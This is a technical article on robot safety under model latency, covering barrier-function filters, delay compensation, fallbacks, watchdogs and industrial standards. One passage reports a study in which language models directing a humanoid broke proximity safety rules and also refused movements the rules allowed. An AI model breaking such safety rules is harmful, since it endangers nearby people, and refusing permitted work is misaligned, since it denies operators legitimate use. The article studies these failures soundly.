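The safety layer also limits the car's speed, using the earlier stopping formula with the layer's own worst-case latency. It replaces the sensing range in that formula with the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, minus a safety margin. In the paper's example, the lidar has a range of 100 m, but the speed limit of 17.71 m/s for an obstacle 0.75 m high implies that this distance is only about 21 m. A few laser beams may hit such an obstacle from further away, but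 the algorithm is not guaranteed to distinguish it from the road.

The example assumes a latency of 10 ms. In the paper's measurements, the safety layer's two parts took up to 48 ms together, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. If the car had to wait 600 ms for a large model instead, the limit would be 13.8 m/s.

To test the design, the researchers simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle and deleted that vehicle from the driving software's list of objects. They ran 2,400 simulations, including comparison runs without the fault and runs in which the car braked immediately. The safety layer produced the same outcomes as immediate braking at starting speeds below the limit, but more collisions above it. The researchers also ran the algorithm on recorded data from real roads, where it missed none of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic check had flagged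 163 of these as possible misses, but after inspecting them manually, the researchers attributed them to inaccurate labels or to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into parts.

The guarantee covers obstacles that are taller than the chosen minimum and are either still or moving away. It also assumes that data passed between the layers are always fresh. A hand reaching across a table may meet none of these conditions.

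A robot arm would also need a stricter rule in the first step. Perception Simplex does not intervene if the driving software has detected the obstacle, but a VLA can process an image of a hand and still follow its old plan. The safety layer for an arm should therefore check the arm's next movement, regardless of what the VLA has detected.

### How a control barrier function limits a command

A safety filter checks every command and changes it only as much as safety requires, so it can slow a robot gradually instead of waiting until only full braking will do. Many filters use a control barrier function, *h*, which is zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. As Molnar, Kiss and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment*, the robot stays safe if every command satisfies

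*rate of change of h ≥ −α · h*

where *α* is a positive constant. When *h* is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it must fall more and more slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all.

Suppose *h* is the distance *d* between a gripper and a person who is standing still, and *α* is 2 per second. If the gripper approaches at speed *v*, the distance falls at that rate, so the condition becomes

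*v ≤ 2d*

The gripper may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away, and at up to 0.5 m/s when it is 0.25 m away. At 0.5 m, the filter doesn't change a VLA command of 0.8 m/s, but it lowers a command of 1.5 m/s to 1 m/s. It always allows motion away from the person or sideways. A gripper that stays within the limit keeps getting closer to the person but never reaches them. In practice, *h* would be the distance minus a fixed gap, so that the gripper stops short of the person.

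When a robot has several joints and must avoid several obstacles, the filter solves a small optimization problem at every control step. It looks for a command that satisfies the condition for every obstacle and is as close as possible to the VLA's command. A computer can usually do this in milliseconds.

Molnar and colleagues extend the method to moving surroundings. A person approaching at speed *w* also closes the distance, so the gripper's speed limit becomes *v ≤ 2d − w*. At a distance of 0.5 m, if the person approaches at 0.4 m/s, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.6 m/s. If the person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the limit is −0.6 m/s, so the gripper has to back away at 0.6 m/s or more.

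The filter must also allow for measurement errors. If the person could be 5 cm closer than measured and moving 0.2 m/s faster, the limit of 0.6 m/s drops to 0.3 m/s. The guarantee holds only if the true errors stay within the assumed bounds.

### What a delay does to the filter

A delayed command takes effect when the robot is already closer to the person. Suppose the gripper is 0.5 m from the person and approaching at 1 m/s, and commands take effect after 0.2 seconds. The gripper will be 0.3 m away by then, so the safety filter has to set the speed limit for that distance and may allow only 0.6 m/s.

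A filter that ignores the delay can fail badly, because it applies its rule correctly but to out-of-date distances. Suppose the delay is 0.4 seconds and the gripper starts 0.5 m from a person, moving at the permitted 1 m/s. It travels 0.4 m before it begins to slow, and it reaches the person after about half a second, still moving at 0.77 m/s.

The remedy is predictor feedback, which applies the filter's condition to a forecast of the robot's position. The person's movement is harder to forecast. In the 0.2-second example, someone walking toward the gripper covers 32 cm during the delay, slightly more than the predicted gap of 30 cm. If the filter cannot rule this out, it must slow the gripper well before the gap shrinks to 0.5 m.

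The delay can also change which manoeuvre is safe. In a simulation by Molnar and colleagues, a Segway (a two-wheeled balancing vehicle) had to pass under a moving obstacle. Without a delay, it leaned backwards and went straight under. With a delay, it approached, reversed to make room, and then leaned forwards to pass.

Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, set out what such a guarantee requires:

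- The delay is constant, and the filter knows its length.
- The filter has an accurate model of how the robot moves. If the model or the assumed delay is slightly wrong, the effect of the error must stay within a known bound.
- The robot remains safe throughout the first delay period, because the filter cannot recall commands already sent. If a gripper 0.5 m from a person already has 0.2 seconds of commands to approach at 3 m/s, no later command can prevent contact.

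Jitter breaks the first of these conditions unless the system holds every command until a fixed deadline.

Their paper also deals with the limits of motors and brakes. Suppose a robot moving at 2 m/s is 0.4 m from a person. The rule *v ≤ 2d* allows only 0.8 m/s, but a robot braking at 4 m/s² needs 42 cm to slow to that speed, so it cannot follow the rule. Kiss and colleagues therefore treat the actuator limit as a second safety condition and derive a test of whether there is always a command that satisfies both. Including the braking distance in *h* makes a conflict less likely, because the robot then starts to slow down earlier.

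To handle prediction errors, the method adds a margin that is large near the edge of the safe region and shrinks further inside it. The robot stays safe as long as the effect of the errors is smaller than the margin allows for. Otherwise, it may cross the edge, but only by a bounded amount that grows with the error.

The researchers simulated a car closing in on a slower one, with a delay of 1.2 seconds between command and response. With a filter that ignored the delay, the car broke both the safe-distance rule and the braking limit. With an exact forecast, it kept to both. When the filter assumed a delay of only 0.6 seconds, the car came too close unless the filter included the extra margin. The researchers have not yet tested the method on hardware, and the lead car in the simulation drove at a constant speed, which is much easier to predict than the movement of a person's hand.

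### Which objects should the robot avoid?

A safety filter that kept the gripper away from every object would stop the robot from picking anything up. The filter has to exempt the object the robot is supposed to touch and treat the others as obstacles. A vision-language model can identify that object from the instruction and an image, but not within a 50 ms control step.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a safety layer that fits onto an existing VLA. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such filters consult the vision-language model only once, at the start of a task. The filter's list of obstacles and their positions can be wrong as soon as something moves.

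Park and colleagues found that the VLA itself contains much of the missing information. A model like π0.5 has many attention heads, small components that determine how strongly each part of the image influences the next stage of the computation. The researchers recorded all of them during four test episodes and chose one that consistently focused on the object the robot was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, needs no additional training of the VLA and works as follows:

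1. At the start, a small vision model outlines every movable object, and the filter fits an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around each one.
2. At every control step, the vision model finds the objects again, and the filter moves the ellipsoids to their new positions.
3. The object with the most attention relative to its size in the image becomes the target. If no object has a clear lead, the filter treats all of them as obstacles.
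4. A control barrier function adjusts the gripper's movement to keep it away from the obstacles. If no safe movement exists, the robot stops.

The filter took 49.3 ms per step on average, including 19.3 ms to find the objects and 11.4 ms to solve the optimization problem. One run of π0.5 took 243 ms and produced eight actions. The filter could therefore respond to a moving obstacle several times before the next plan from π0.5 arrived.

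The simulated robot took a new action every 50 ms, which left only 0.7 ms to spare on average. A margin that small suggests that some steps missed the deadline. The computer had two powerful workstation graphics cards, one for the VLA and one for the filter and simulator. Few mobile robots could carry that much computing power.

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS to no filter and to a fixed filter, which received one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. In the tests below, an obstacle moved into the robot's path for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. The figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

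| Filter | Episodes with a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| Fixed obstacle position | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

A filter that knew only the obstacle's starting position was almost useless once the obstacle moved. Updating the positions prevented most of the collisions without lowering the average completion rate, but the effect on completions varied widely between groups of tasks. In one group, completions rose from 49% without a filter to 79% with KNOWS, probably because collisions had been ruining the task. In another, they fell from 87% to 67%. A filter can push the gripper off the path that the VLA planned, and the VLA cannot adapt until its next run.

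When obstacles were stationary, collisions were slightly more common with KNOWS (27% of episodes) than with the fixed filter (21%). The fixed filter received exact positions from the simulator, while KNOWS estimated them from camera images.

Collisions in more than a quarter of episodes are far too many for a robot working next to people. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow or upper arm can still hit something. Errors in the estimated positions and shapes cause other collisions. Park and colleagues also simplified the mathematics, and describe their barrier function as a practical margin rather than a formal guarantee.

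The experiments did not include people, and the method would have to change before it could protect them. KNOWS fits its ellipsoids only at the start and looks for movable objects, so it would have no ellipsoid marking a hand that entered later. The filter also depends on the VLA to identify the target. If the VLA mistakes a hand for part of the mug, the filter may remove the hand from its list of obstacles. Because the attention used to identify the target comes from the VLA's latest run, the choice of target can be several hundred milliseconds old even when the obstacle positions are up to date.

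The attention signal may also be useful as a warning. In 80 episodes on long tasks, the researchers measured how strongly the chosen head focused on the correct object early on. When they compared a successful episode with a failed one, the successful episode had the stronger focus about 89% of the time. A robot could slow down when the focus is weak, but the measure predicts task failure, which is not necessarily dangerous.

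### Large models as safety monitors

A large model can also watch for danger while other software controls the robot. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans tasks and hands the movements to a separate VLA. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, similarly says that it brings a robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

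Neither announcement gives how long the robot takes to stop after a person approaches. Hansen and Xu write of "sub-second latency" and report an error of 0.96 seconds on a test of finding key moments in videos. That error is the average gap between the moment the model picked and the correct one, not a reaction time. If the model took one second to trigger a stop, the arm in the earlier separation example would need a gap of about 3.2 m, compared with 0.89 m for a reaction time of 100 ms.

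Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the Gemini Robotics 1.5 models are designed to stop work when people enter the robot's operating area, but adds that "this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The documentation for the newer model, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

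Using a language model as a monitor raises problems besides speed. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether models directing a humanoid would follow simple safety rules. The robot had to slow to 30% of its maximum speed when a person was within 1 m and stop when the person was within 0.5 m. The test used only text, and the models could request the person's distance as a number, so they did not have to judge it from an image.

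Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely or never broke the rules in sessions of 100 commands, while the older GPT-4o-mini broke them up to 13 times in a session. When the researchers shortened the conversation history to save computation, GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 3.8 to 7.2 violations per session. Larger and newer models would probably do better, but a few lines of ordinary code can enforce the same rule every time, so even a low rate of violations matters.

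The models also made the opposite mistake of refusing movements that the rules allowed. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently reduced the speed to the permitted level instead of refusing to move. Users may be tempted to switch off a monitor that often stops a robot for no reason.

One of the rules required the robot to stop if its camera disconnected. Bajrami and colleagues allowed 500 ms for this because each request had to travel to models in the cloud and back. In that time, a robot moving at 1 m/s and a person walking toward it get 1.3 m closer. The researchers conclude that conventional software should enforce the numerical limits, and that language models should handle rules that are hard to put into numbers, such as not handing someone a tool blade first.

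### Widening the margin as an answer ages

If a slow model identifies an object as a box, the robot may pass close to it. But the model's answer is based on an earlier image, and someone may have reached for the box since then. Treating every object as a person would be safer, but a box left in the robot's path could then block it indefinitely. If the robot instead trusts the latest answer until the next one arrives, it may pass far too close to a person in the meantime.

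A filter can instead widen the margin as the answer gets older. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the object is a person, or that a person is now touching it. After each answer, *p* drifts back toward a cautious default:

*p = default + (p after the answer − default) × e^(−age / τ)*

The constant *τ* sets how quickly the answer loses its influence. Suppose the default is 0.7, the model has just put *p* at 0.1, *τ* is one second and the full margin for a person is 50 cm. If the filter multiplies the full margin by *p*, the robot keeps these distances:

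| Age of the answer | *p* | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.10 | 5 cm |
| 0.5 s | 0.34 | 17 cm |
| 1 s | 0.48 | 24 cm |
| 2 s | 0.62 | 31 cm |

An answer's age has to count from when the camera captured the image. If the model takes 0.5 seconds to answer, the answer is already 0.5 seconds old when it arrives, so the margin should start at 17 cm. Counting from the answer's arrival would make the margin too small from then on.

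The formula also wrongly shrinks the margin after the model has detected a person. If *p* starts at 1, it falls toward 0.7 even though nothing indicates that the person has left. A more cautious filter would keep the full margin until a new image showed that the person had gone.

There is little hardware evidence for this approach. In 2026, filters were tested in eleven runs on one small arm. A filter whose safety margin widened as the model's latest answer aged kept the tool outside the obstacle's detected outline in all three of its runs. A filter that treated the latest answer as current let the tool enter the outline in one of six runs, after the camera software briefly lost track of the obstacle. In the other two runs, the filter always assumed a person was present, and the arm never moved while the obstacle was there. Three runs are too few to show much about how often the tool would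 enter the outline, and the ageing margin may have helped only because it was wider.

A margin that grows as the model's answer ages also cannot protect someone who moves quickly. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 80 cm in half a second, while the margin in the table grows by 12 cm. A fast layer that measures distances therefore has to run continuously and use the large model's answers only to adjust how much room it keeps.

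### What the layer can guarantee and what it cannot detect

The safety layers with the strongest guarantees do very little. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a humanoid that works in an area with one open side. A light curtain, a row of light beams across the opening, stops the robot whenever anything interrupts a beam. The robot must then stand still until someone resets the system by hand. It also has a lidar that can stop it in front of obstacles, but the safety case leaves this function out because nobody has established how reliable it is or whether it is independent of the rest of the robot.

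The light curtain works however late the robot's model is and needs no information about the task, but it detects only that something has crossed the boundary. It suits a factory cell that people rarely enter, but a kitchen robot behind a light curtain would stop every time someone came to cook. The light curtain must also be reset by hand, whereas Gemini Robotics ER 2 restarts the robot when its own model concludes that the area is clear. If the model is wrong, the robot starts moving with a person beside it.

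Distance rules also miss hazards that have little to do with distance. Suppose a robot is pouring boiling water into a mug next to someone's hand. The gripper is 30 cm above the hand, so a filter with a 20 cm margin won't intervene. To detect the danger, the filter would have to account for the water's temperature and where it could splash.

Engineers can cover some of these cases with cautious defaults that a fast program can check. For example, the robot could treat every open container as hot and keep it upright whenever a person is within a metre. A large model could lift the restriction for a few seconds after recognizing that the container holds cold water. If the model's answer came late, the robot would keep the container upright while it waited, and nobody would get burned. This approach makes the robot slower and works only for hazards that someone anticipated.

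## What should a robot do when an answer comes too late?

When its model misses a deadline, a robot should switch to a fallback that engineers chose in advance, and it should do so before it runs out of planned actions. Stopping is often the safest fallback, but not for an arm that is pressing on someone's hand, and an abrupt stop can make a humanoid fall over.

The arm described earlier uses 50-action chunks and starts a new model run every 25 control steps. The model usually returns a new chunk within 100 ms. If it takes longer, nobody would notice at first, because the arm keeps moving on stored actions, but these run out 500 ms after the model run starts.

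When an answer comes too late, the robot's behavior depends on its local controller. An arm that receives target positions holds the last one. A wheeled base that receives speeds may keep driving at the last speed, and an arm that receives motor torques may sag or keep pushing. Unless the developers have chosen a fallback, the outcome depends on a default setting they may never have checked.

### Every fallback is wrong somewhere

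| Fallback | Where it works | Where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the stored actions | The reply is slightly late and nothing nearby is moving | A hand has entered the path since the last image |
| Slow down | The reply will probably come soon | A mobile robot is crossing a forklift's route |
| Hold position | An arm is carrying a load through free space | The arm is pressing a hand against a table |
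| Retreat | The way back is clear | The gripper has caught someone's sleeve |
| Cut motor power | The motors or their controller may be faulty | The arm drops its load on someone |
| Stop and wait for help | The robot is in a fenced cell | The robot is blocking a doorway during a fire |

In the earlier force example, a stiff arm pressed on a hand with an extra 200 N after following an old plan for 400 ms. Holding position would keep that force on the hand until someone freed the hand, whereas moving back 4 cm would remove the extra force. Letting the joints go slack might also help, unless the arm was holding a heavy box above the hand.

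The right fallback therefore depends on what the robot is doing, but the model that could judge this is the one whose answer is late. Developers could have the model choose a fallback in advance with each chunk of actions, such as "hold level" while the robot carries soup. A small local program would then only have to look it up. Contact sensors should be able to override the stored choice, because it can go out of date.

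In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) discusses the similar problem of robots that lose permission to continue partway through an action, and recommends approving exit states in advance and testing them by interrupting the robot at random points. Random tests can miss short dangerous moments. If stopping is dangerous during 2% of a task, 100 random interruptions have a 13% chance of missing that part, so testers should also deliberately interrupt the robot while it grasps, pours or hands something over.

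### Setting a deadline

A watchdog timer is a countdown that triggers the fallback if valid new actions do not arrive in time. The stored actions must outlast the remaining wait plus the time needed to brake, so that the arm can slow down along its planned path:

*latest deadline = time covered by stored actions − braking time − time to notice*

The arm in the separation example needs 300 ms to stop from 1 m/s. If the timer needs one control step (20 ms) to notice the missed deadline, the arm described above can wait 500 − 300 − 20 = 180 ms for a reply. The result depends on how soon the robot starts a new run:

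| New run starts after | Time covered by stored actions | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 700 ms | 380 ms |
| 25 steps | 500 ms | 180 ms |
| 30 steps | 400 ms | 80 ms |
| 40 steps | 200 ms | None |

With a usual latency of 100 ms, a robot that started each run after 30 steps would trigger its fallback every time. If it started them after 40 steps, the stored actions would not last through the braking time. The rule includes some margin, because an arm that brakes steadily travels only half as far as it would at full speed in the same time.

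In the first three rows, the arm starts braking at most 700 ms after the observation behind its current actions. Starting runs earlier gives a slow run more time without raising this limit. Excluding camera and motor delays, a 700 ms reaction time requires a separation of 2.45 m at 1 m/s. If the workplace has less room, the arm needs an earlier deadline, a lower speed or a separate sensor that can stop it.

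The timer should run on separate hardware, because a crash of the model's computer could otherwise disable the timer too. It also has to count from when the image was captured. In *FluxVLA Engine*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) note that a deployment interface must track observation times, committed actions and communication delays, and handle failures. If a reply arrives after braking has begun, the robot should discard it, because it was computed for a position the arm may never have reached.

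People can also slow a model down deliberately (Gu, Gao and colleagues, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, 2026), so its usual latency is not a safe basis for a guarantee.

### Fallbacks in a robot factory

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *ROSA*, describe a system in which many factory robots share a group of servers. Each robot checks the deadlines itself, because a network fault or an overloaded server can delay any reply. Engineers set the deadlines and fallbacks in a configuration file. The paper's example for a product inspection task is:

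| Model | Deadline | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Action model | 500 ms | Stop and resend the request |
| Planner | 2 s | Use the last plan |
| Safety checker | 500 ms | Stop and replan |
| Progress monitor | 2 s | Stop and resend the request |

After three missed deadlines in a row, the robot stops and calls a person. Engineers can also have it return to a default safe position when the safety checker raises a warning.

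The scheduler assumes synchronous execution, in which the robot stands still while it waits for actions, so "stop and resend" only lengthens the pause. A robot executing actions asynchronously would still be moving and would have to brake first.

In a test with simulated requests from 32 robots, ROSA answered 99.96% of action requests within the 200 ms deadline. A simpler system that divided the same eight processors equally among the models, without limiting requests, met none of these deadlines. With 64 robots, ROSA answered 97.2% of action requests on time. At the reported action rates, each robot would miss a deadline about every 15 minutes in the 32-robot fleet and about every half minute in the 64-robot fleet.

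Jiang and colleagues do not report a test of the fallbacks, so the results show how often robots would need them but not whether they work safely. The safety checker's worst-case reaction time is also one second, even if it never misses a deadline, because it runs twice a second and may take 500 ms to answer.

### When the reply is on time but the image is old

If a camera freezes, the model may keep answering on time from the same image, and a timer that only checks for replies would not detect the problem. Checking the image's timestamp helps, unless the software puts a new timestamp on an old image. An unchanging image doesn't prove that the camera has frozen, because the robot may be pausing.

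*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the images with the robot's movements. If the joints have moved but the arm in the picture has not, the picture is probably old. When images are only slightly late, the software shifts them to match the arm's current position and checks the resulting actions before the robot executes them. If the images stay frozen, the software stops the robot.

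The researchers tested ActFovea with π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks, with 2,000 episodes per setting. They compared it with a simple rule that held the robot still whenever images were old or repeated.

| Result | No protection | Simple hold rule | ActFovea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with normal images | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| Success with images three frames late | 76.2% | 0% | 86.0% |
| Success with frozen images | 3.05% | 0% | 0% |
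| Timely safe stop with frozen images | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the images froze, the robot carried out an average of 2.0 more actions after ActFovea detected the fault, compared with 259.2 in a version without the stopping function. Neither count includes actions taken before the fault was detected. The simple rule held the robot still most of the time but never ended the episode, so the researchers did not count it as a safe stop.

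A "safe stop" here means only that the software suppressed the robot's motion. Yu and colleagues do not guarantee that the arm will avoid collisions, and the tests included no situation in which holding still would injure someone.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Engineers distinguish three stop categories, which IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines:

| Category | What the machine does | Main drawback |
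|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts motor power immediately | The robot may coast, drop a load or fall |
| 1 | Brakes under power, then cuts it | The motors and their controller must still work |
| 2 | Brakes under power and keeps it on | A fault could start the robot moving again |

A protective stop triggers automatically, for example when someone interrupts a light curtain, while an emergency stop needs a person to press a button. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that it ends with the power off. Category 2 suits a short delay, because the robot can hold its load and resume quickly. A separate safety function should then monitor the standstill and cut the power if the robot moves.

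None of these stops should depend on the VLA. If the stop button only sent the model a new instruction, the arm would keep moving at least until the next run ended, and indefinitely if the model had crashed. The button or sensor should act on the motors through a separate safety controller. Even Jiang and colleagues' design, which runs the large models on distant servers, keeps emergency stopping on the robot.

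### What the industrial standard requires

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as protective stops. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the standard puts a robot in Class I if its arm weighs no more than 10 kg, exerts no more than 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s. All other robots are in Class II.

Safety functions in Class II robots must reach performance level d or safety integrity level 2, both of which require less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Class I robots need only performance level b or safety integrity level 1, which allow up to ten times as many dangerous failures.

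Several other requirements bear directly on delay:

- The manufacturer must document the response times of the safety functions.
- Safety-related communication needs protection against delayed and corrupted messages.
- The arm must stay in a safe position if the power fails.
- The manufacturer must measure stopping times and distances at 33%, 66% and 100% of maximum speed, load and reach, unless the robot has safety functions that limit them.

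These rules do not set a maximum latency for a VLA that only proposes movements. If the VLA itself had to detect a person and trigger the stop, the manufacturer would have to document a response time and show that the model meets it reliably.

Testing alone could hardly show that dangerous delays are rare enough. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once per million hours, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of operation without one. That would take one robot 342 years, or 1,000 robots about four months of continuous operation. A change to the model or its computer could then invalidate the result.

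The failure rates also apply mainly to hardware faults. The standards control software errors through rules for development and checking, which are hard to apply to a large neural network. A timer and a stop path that work without the model are easier to certify. The model's latency then determines how often the robot stops, while safety depends on the timer, the brakes and a suitable fallback.

### When stopping means falling

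A category 0 stop is dangerous for a robot that has to balance. If a 60 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops from 0.9 m to 0.1 m, it releases about 470 joules, compared with 2.5 joules for the 5 kg arm in the earlier collision example.

A walking humanoid cannot simply freeze, either. In the pendulum model used earlier, a robot moving at speed *v* comes to rest over its foot only if it places the foot ahead of its centre of mass by

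*distance = v · √(height of the centre of mass ÷ g)*

To stop, a legged robot walking at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground needs a foot about 30 cm ahead of its centre of mass. A safe stop may therefore need another step, and the controller has to find a clear place for the foot. If a person is standing there, the robot may have to step sideways.

Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, uses a category 1 stop. The motors stay powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Digit also has a safety controller for functions that meet performance level d.

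Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling lowers the centre of mass and could give the robot a position it can hold without power. However, the robot needs working sensors, motors and balance software to kneel. If the balance controller fails, it may have no safe way to stop, so people may need to stay at least the robot's full height away.

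### A standard for balancing robots

According to a proposal published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the ISO standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap but is still a draft. As of June 2026, ISO listed it at stage 30.20, which means the responsible committee had begun consulting on the text.

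The draft covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether on legs, wheels or other supports, and that could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that keep out or restrict the public, so it does not cover household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a human operator controls entirely. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into their workplaces.

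The component maker Novanta, which takes part in the working group, says development began in July 2025 and should take three years (*How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*). Publication would come around mid-2028, after further review and voting. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

Other groups are working on the same gap. The Robot Report describes a study group that called for measures of stability, test methods, and standards that cover how robots respond to a fall. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including electrical and mechanical safety.

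### Needless stops and missed ones

A stricter deadline reduces how long the robot can move on old information but causes more needless stops. Suppose the example arm starts two model runs a second, and one run in 1,000 misses the 180 ms deadline. The arm then stops about 58 times in an eight-hour shift. If a person is in its path 1% of the time, about 57 of those stops protect nobody. But without the deadline, a run would take longer than 180 ms while a person is in the path about once every two shifts.

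Too many needless stops can make a robot useless, as the simple hold rule did in Yu and colleagues' test with late images. Stopping can be worth a small loss of performance, though. With frozen images, the unprotected robot completed 3% of tasks. With ActFovea, it completed none of these, but it no longer continued blindly in the rest.

Slowing down first can reduce the number of full stops. When the example arm detects the missed deadline, it has 30 cm of planned path left and can stop within 15 cm. If it instead slows to half speed, it can wait another 450 ms for a reply before braking and still stop within the 30 cm. A late reply then often causes only a brief slowdown, but the arm may travel twice as far on its old plan as it would if it braked immediately. The arm can slow down and wait if the area is clear, but it should stop at once if a separate scanner detects someone nearby.
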